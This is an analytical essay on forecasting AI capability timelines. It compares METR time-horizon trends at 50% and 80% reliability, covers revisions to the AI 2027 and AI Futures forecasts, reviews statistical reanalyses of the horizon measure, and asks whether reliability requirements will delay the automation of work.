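| Target | 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 80% success, same pace | 80% success, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
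| Work month (167 hours) | 7 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 29 months | 40 months |

At the same pace, requiring 80% success adds eight months to both forecasts. At the slower pace, it adds about 15 months to the work-month forecast and 20 to the work-year forecast.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. They projected that the 80% horizon would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A commenter in a discussion started by tdko read this as predicting four hours by the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. By December the best measured 80% horizon was still only about half an hour, an eighth of those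 four hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 11 months behind.

The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why, in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

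A simple extrapolation suggests that the faster pace of progress mattered more than the lower requirement. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour, roughly Opus 4.6's, and a year means 2,000 working hours, reaching three years takes 69 months with a 5.5-month doubling time. Lowering the requirement to one year saves 9 months, while shortening the doubling time to 4 months saves 19. The group's model is more complicated and allows the trend to accelerate, but the pace of progress probably mattered more there too.

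By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, making the engineers five times as fast.

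Uplift should already account for the time engineers spend checking and repairing the AI's work, so forecasters who use it to measure reliability don't have to choose between thresholds of 80% and 99%. They still have to guess how much uplift would make the engineers unnecessary.

The largest revision came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

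METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. That comparison is about how much AI speeds up research, so a company can be ahead on it while its models are behind on reliability. In July the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress on the scenario's numerical predictions from about 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%.

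Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Cotra's correction and METR's November update

Forecasts of the 50% horizon have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress had not occurred. Such progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then, more than three times GPT-5's. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

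On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was persuaded more by the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone who needed an agent to work unsupervised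 could have seen much less progress in the same results.

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier record, since five hours in November 2025 would grow to about 50 hours a year later at that pace.

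Cotra's January median was therefore too low, and a 40-hour week is at the 80th percentile of that forecast. Her March guess may be somewhat high, because going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months at the current pace. But "about a work week" is a rough figure, and METR has changed its tasks since she made the forecasts.

The November update also included tasks that a program can't easily grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can't apply the 3.6-month doubling time to designing evaluations, because there is no time horizon to extrapolate from when models never succeed at the task.

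Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that it may have sped up less on work whose answers are harder to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Whether the 50% and 80% horizons have diverged

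GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The ratio was about ten for Opus 4.5, because its 50% horizon jumped to around five hours while its 80% horizon stayed near half an hour. It was about 11 for Opus 4.6. If the ratio has doubled, a forecast based on 80% success should be 3.6 months later than it would be using GPT-5's ratio.

METR's experiment with altered data, described earlier, makes this divergence less convincing. Removing a few failures on easy tasks cut Opus 4.6's ratio to below 4.5, so those failures had produced most of the gap. Forecasters should ignore the failures if the tasks were broken, but if the model really failed, these are the residual errors that a stricter threshold should detect.

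Extrapolated time horizons appear to be much longer than the horizons models achieve in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. Naam used models' scores on Epoch's capability index to estimate METR horizons, and put the best available model's 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compared the same models instead of the best available, the ratios were 33 and 41.

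The 26.7 hours may be too high. If the 50% horizon was about 40 hours in November, a ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons like that of GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 would give an 80% horizon of roughly four to seven hours. That would still be 18 to 36 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

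He discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which matters a great deal at high thresholds. If nobody could complete one request in ten, a model would need 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall, which would nearly halve its horizon under a constant hazard. If nobody could complete one in five, a model would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. A human researcher would face the same limit, so comparing the model with a fixed 80% standard could make it look worse than the person it might replace.

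### Comparing models with people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed threshold with human reliability. A model's horizon would then be the task length at which its success curve crosses that of the people METR hired to attempt the same tasks. GPT-5 was more reliable than those people on tasks up to about 4.5 hours long, although its success rate at that length was below 50%.

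By the human standard, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If these trends continue, models would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026 by the human standard and in November 2030 by the 50% standard.

The faster growth is partly a consequence of how the measure works. On a log-odds scale, both success curves are straight lines that fall as tasks get longer. If the model starts higher but falls faster, the lines cross after

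(model's lead on one-minute tasks) / (difference in slope) doublings of task length

If the lead is 3 and the difference in slope is 0.375, the lines cross after eight doublings, at 256 minutes. Halving the difference in slope moves the crossing to 16 doublings, or about 1,100 hours. If the slopes become equal, the lines never cross, and the horizon is infinite. A modest improvement in how well a model handles longer tasks can therefore greatly lengthen this horizon.

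The post therefore favored a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It predicted that models would pass METR's human baseline at every task length in September 2026. If people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% that the baseline implies, the date would be April 2027. Extrapolating the slope alone gave about 2029, which shows how uncertain these dates are.

According to an addendum, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human slope by late 2025. Yet a year later, leading models still fell short of Epoch's employee standard, so METR's baseline is probably too weak to represent professionals. METR itself gives the baseline little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Extending the human curve implies that people would succeed at only 3% of month-long tasks. One explanation in the post is that such tasks might be unusually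 hard, more like difficult theorems than ordinary projects, but nobody has tested people on them.

The proposal is still right that an employer should compare a model with the person who would otherwise do the work. The earlier cost calculations showed that a 1% human error rate can greatly change the standard a model has to meet, but METR's baseline can't provide the human error rate for most jobs.

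### What the statistical reanalyses change

METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

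This could make the 80% and 50% horizons appear to diverge even if a model's ability rises steadily. The 80% horizon would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30, then slow down as it reached harder tasks, while the 50% horizon would already be past the easier tasks. The 80% horizons of late 2025 were close to 30 minutes, so this may explain some of their apparent stall.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, compared with about 60% expected under METR's method. At its 80% horizon, a model is therefore closer to succeeding consistently on four-fifths of tasks of that length than to succeeding on each one 80% of the time. Someone who could learn which tasks the model fails would need a less demanding threshold for the rest.

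They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November after accounting for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

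At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by only about four months. Errors in the doubling time have a larger effect on distant targets. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, a difference that could bias the doubling time. The human times for long tasks are also mostly estimates. For the January version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

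*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that horizon data show how often models finish tasks of each length, but not how likely they are to fail at each point during a long task. To infer that, one must assume that a model working on the first hour of an eight-hour task behaves as it would on a separate one-hour task. This assumption failed in a controlled experiment, though the experiment covered only two open models and one kind of non-agentic task. If the assumption also fails for agents, an 80% horizon of one hour doesn't mean that a supervisor can leave an agent alone for the first hour of a longer job.

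### Whether reliability will delay automation

In October 2025, Karpathy forecast that employee-like agents were about a decade away, which leaves almost nine years. The horizon trend can be used to estimate what that forecast requires. The table estimates how long after November 2026 models would reach 99.9% reliability on week-long tasks. Each range runs from the estimate based on the constant-hazard curve to the one based on the Weibull curve fitted to GPT-5.

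| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests: 50% horizon of 40 hours | 2029 to 2031 | 2032 to 2035 |
| OpenAI's internal research: 80% horizon of 12 minutes | 2031 to 2032 | 2035 to 2038 |

A date around 2035 therefore requires progress to return to its pre-2025 pace, or reliability to improve more slowly than the horizon trend. Either is plausible, since Naam's figures suggest slower progress on real work, and tasks that depend on judgment may not follow the trend at all. But Karpathy's estimate looks slow for well-specified programming.

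Cotra's March post gives a reason to expect automation sooner. People divide year-long projects into smaller pieces, so an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. If automation required an 80-hour horizon instead of a 2,000-hour one, it would arrive about 17 months sooner at the current pace.

Dividing the work, however, raises the success rate required on each piece. A project of 25 pieces, all of which must succeed, needs about 99.1% success on each to have an 80% chance overall. Under a constant hazard, agents would take the same 17 months to reach that higher rate. Dividing the work therefore helps only if the agents, or the people managing them, can find and redo the failed pieces. Cotra herself thinks the method probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

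Faster research could also bring reliability sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. She assumes that computing power is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter equally, labor must be four to nine times as productive. Accounting for easy discoveries running out raises the figure to perhaps ten, compared with the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

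These gains don't require agents that can work unsupervised, since researchers can benefit greatly from agents that often fail if bad results are quick to reject. But they could use the extra productivity to remove the remaining errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, while acknowledging that one could still appear.

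Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, which METR's results later that month supported. Their claim about the pace of change is harder to test, because an employer who keeps a reviewer after a model becomes reliable could be slow to adopt it or could be guarding sensibly against a rare but serious error that no test has measured.

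*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most distant dates. Its panel forecast when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. This requirement is very strict because the date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets it, so AI could automate most office work in the 2030s without contradicting either forecast.

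Forecasting panels have recently been too cautious about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and Todd's own trend projections for the end of 2026 were too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

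That record is a better guide to the next few years than to when the last occupation will be automated. With driverless cars, outside forecasters were sometimes too cautious about progress over the next few months, and executives were far too optimistic about when the cars would be fully autonomous. Both mistakes could happen again with language models, because abilities that are useful under supervision can arrive years before anyone is willing to remove the supervisor.
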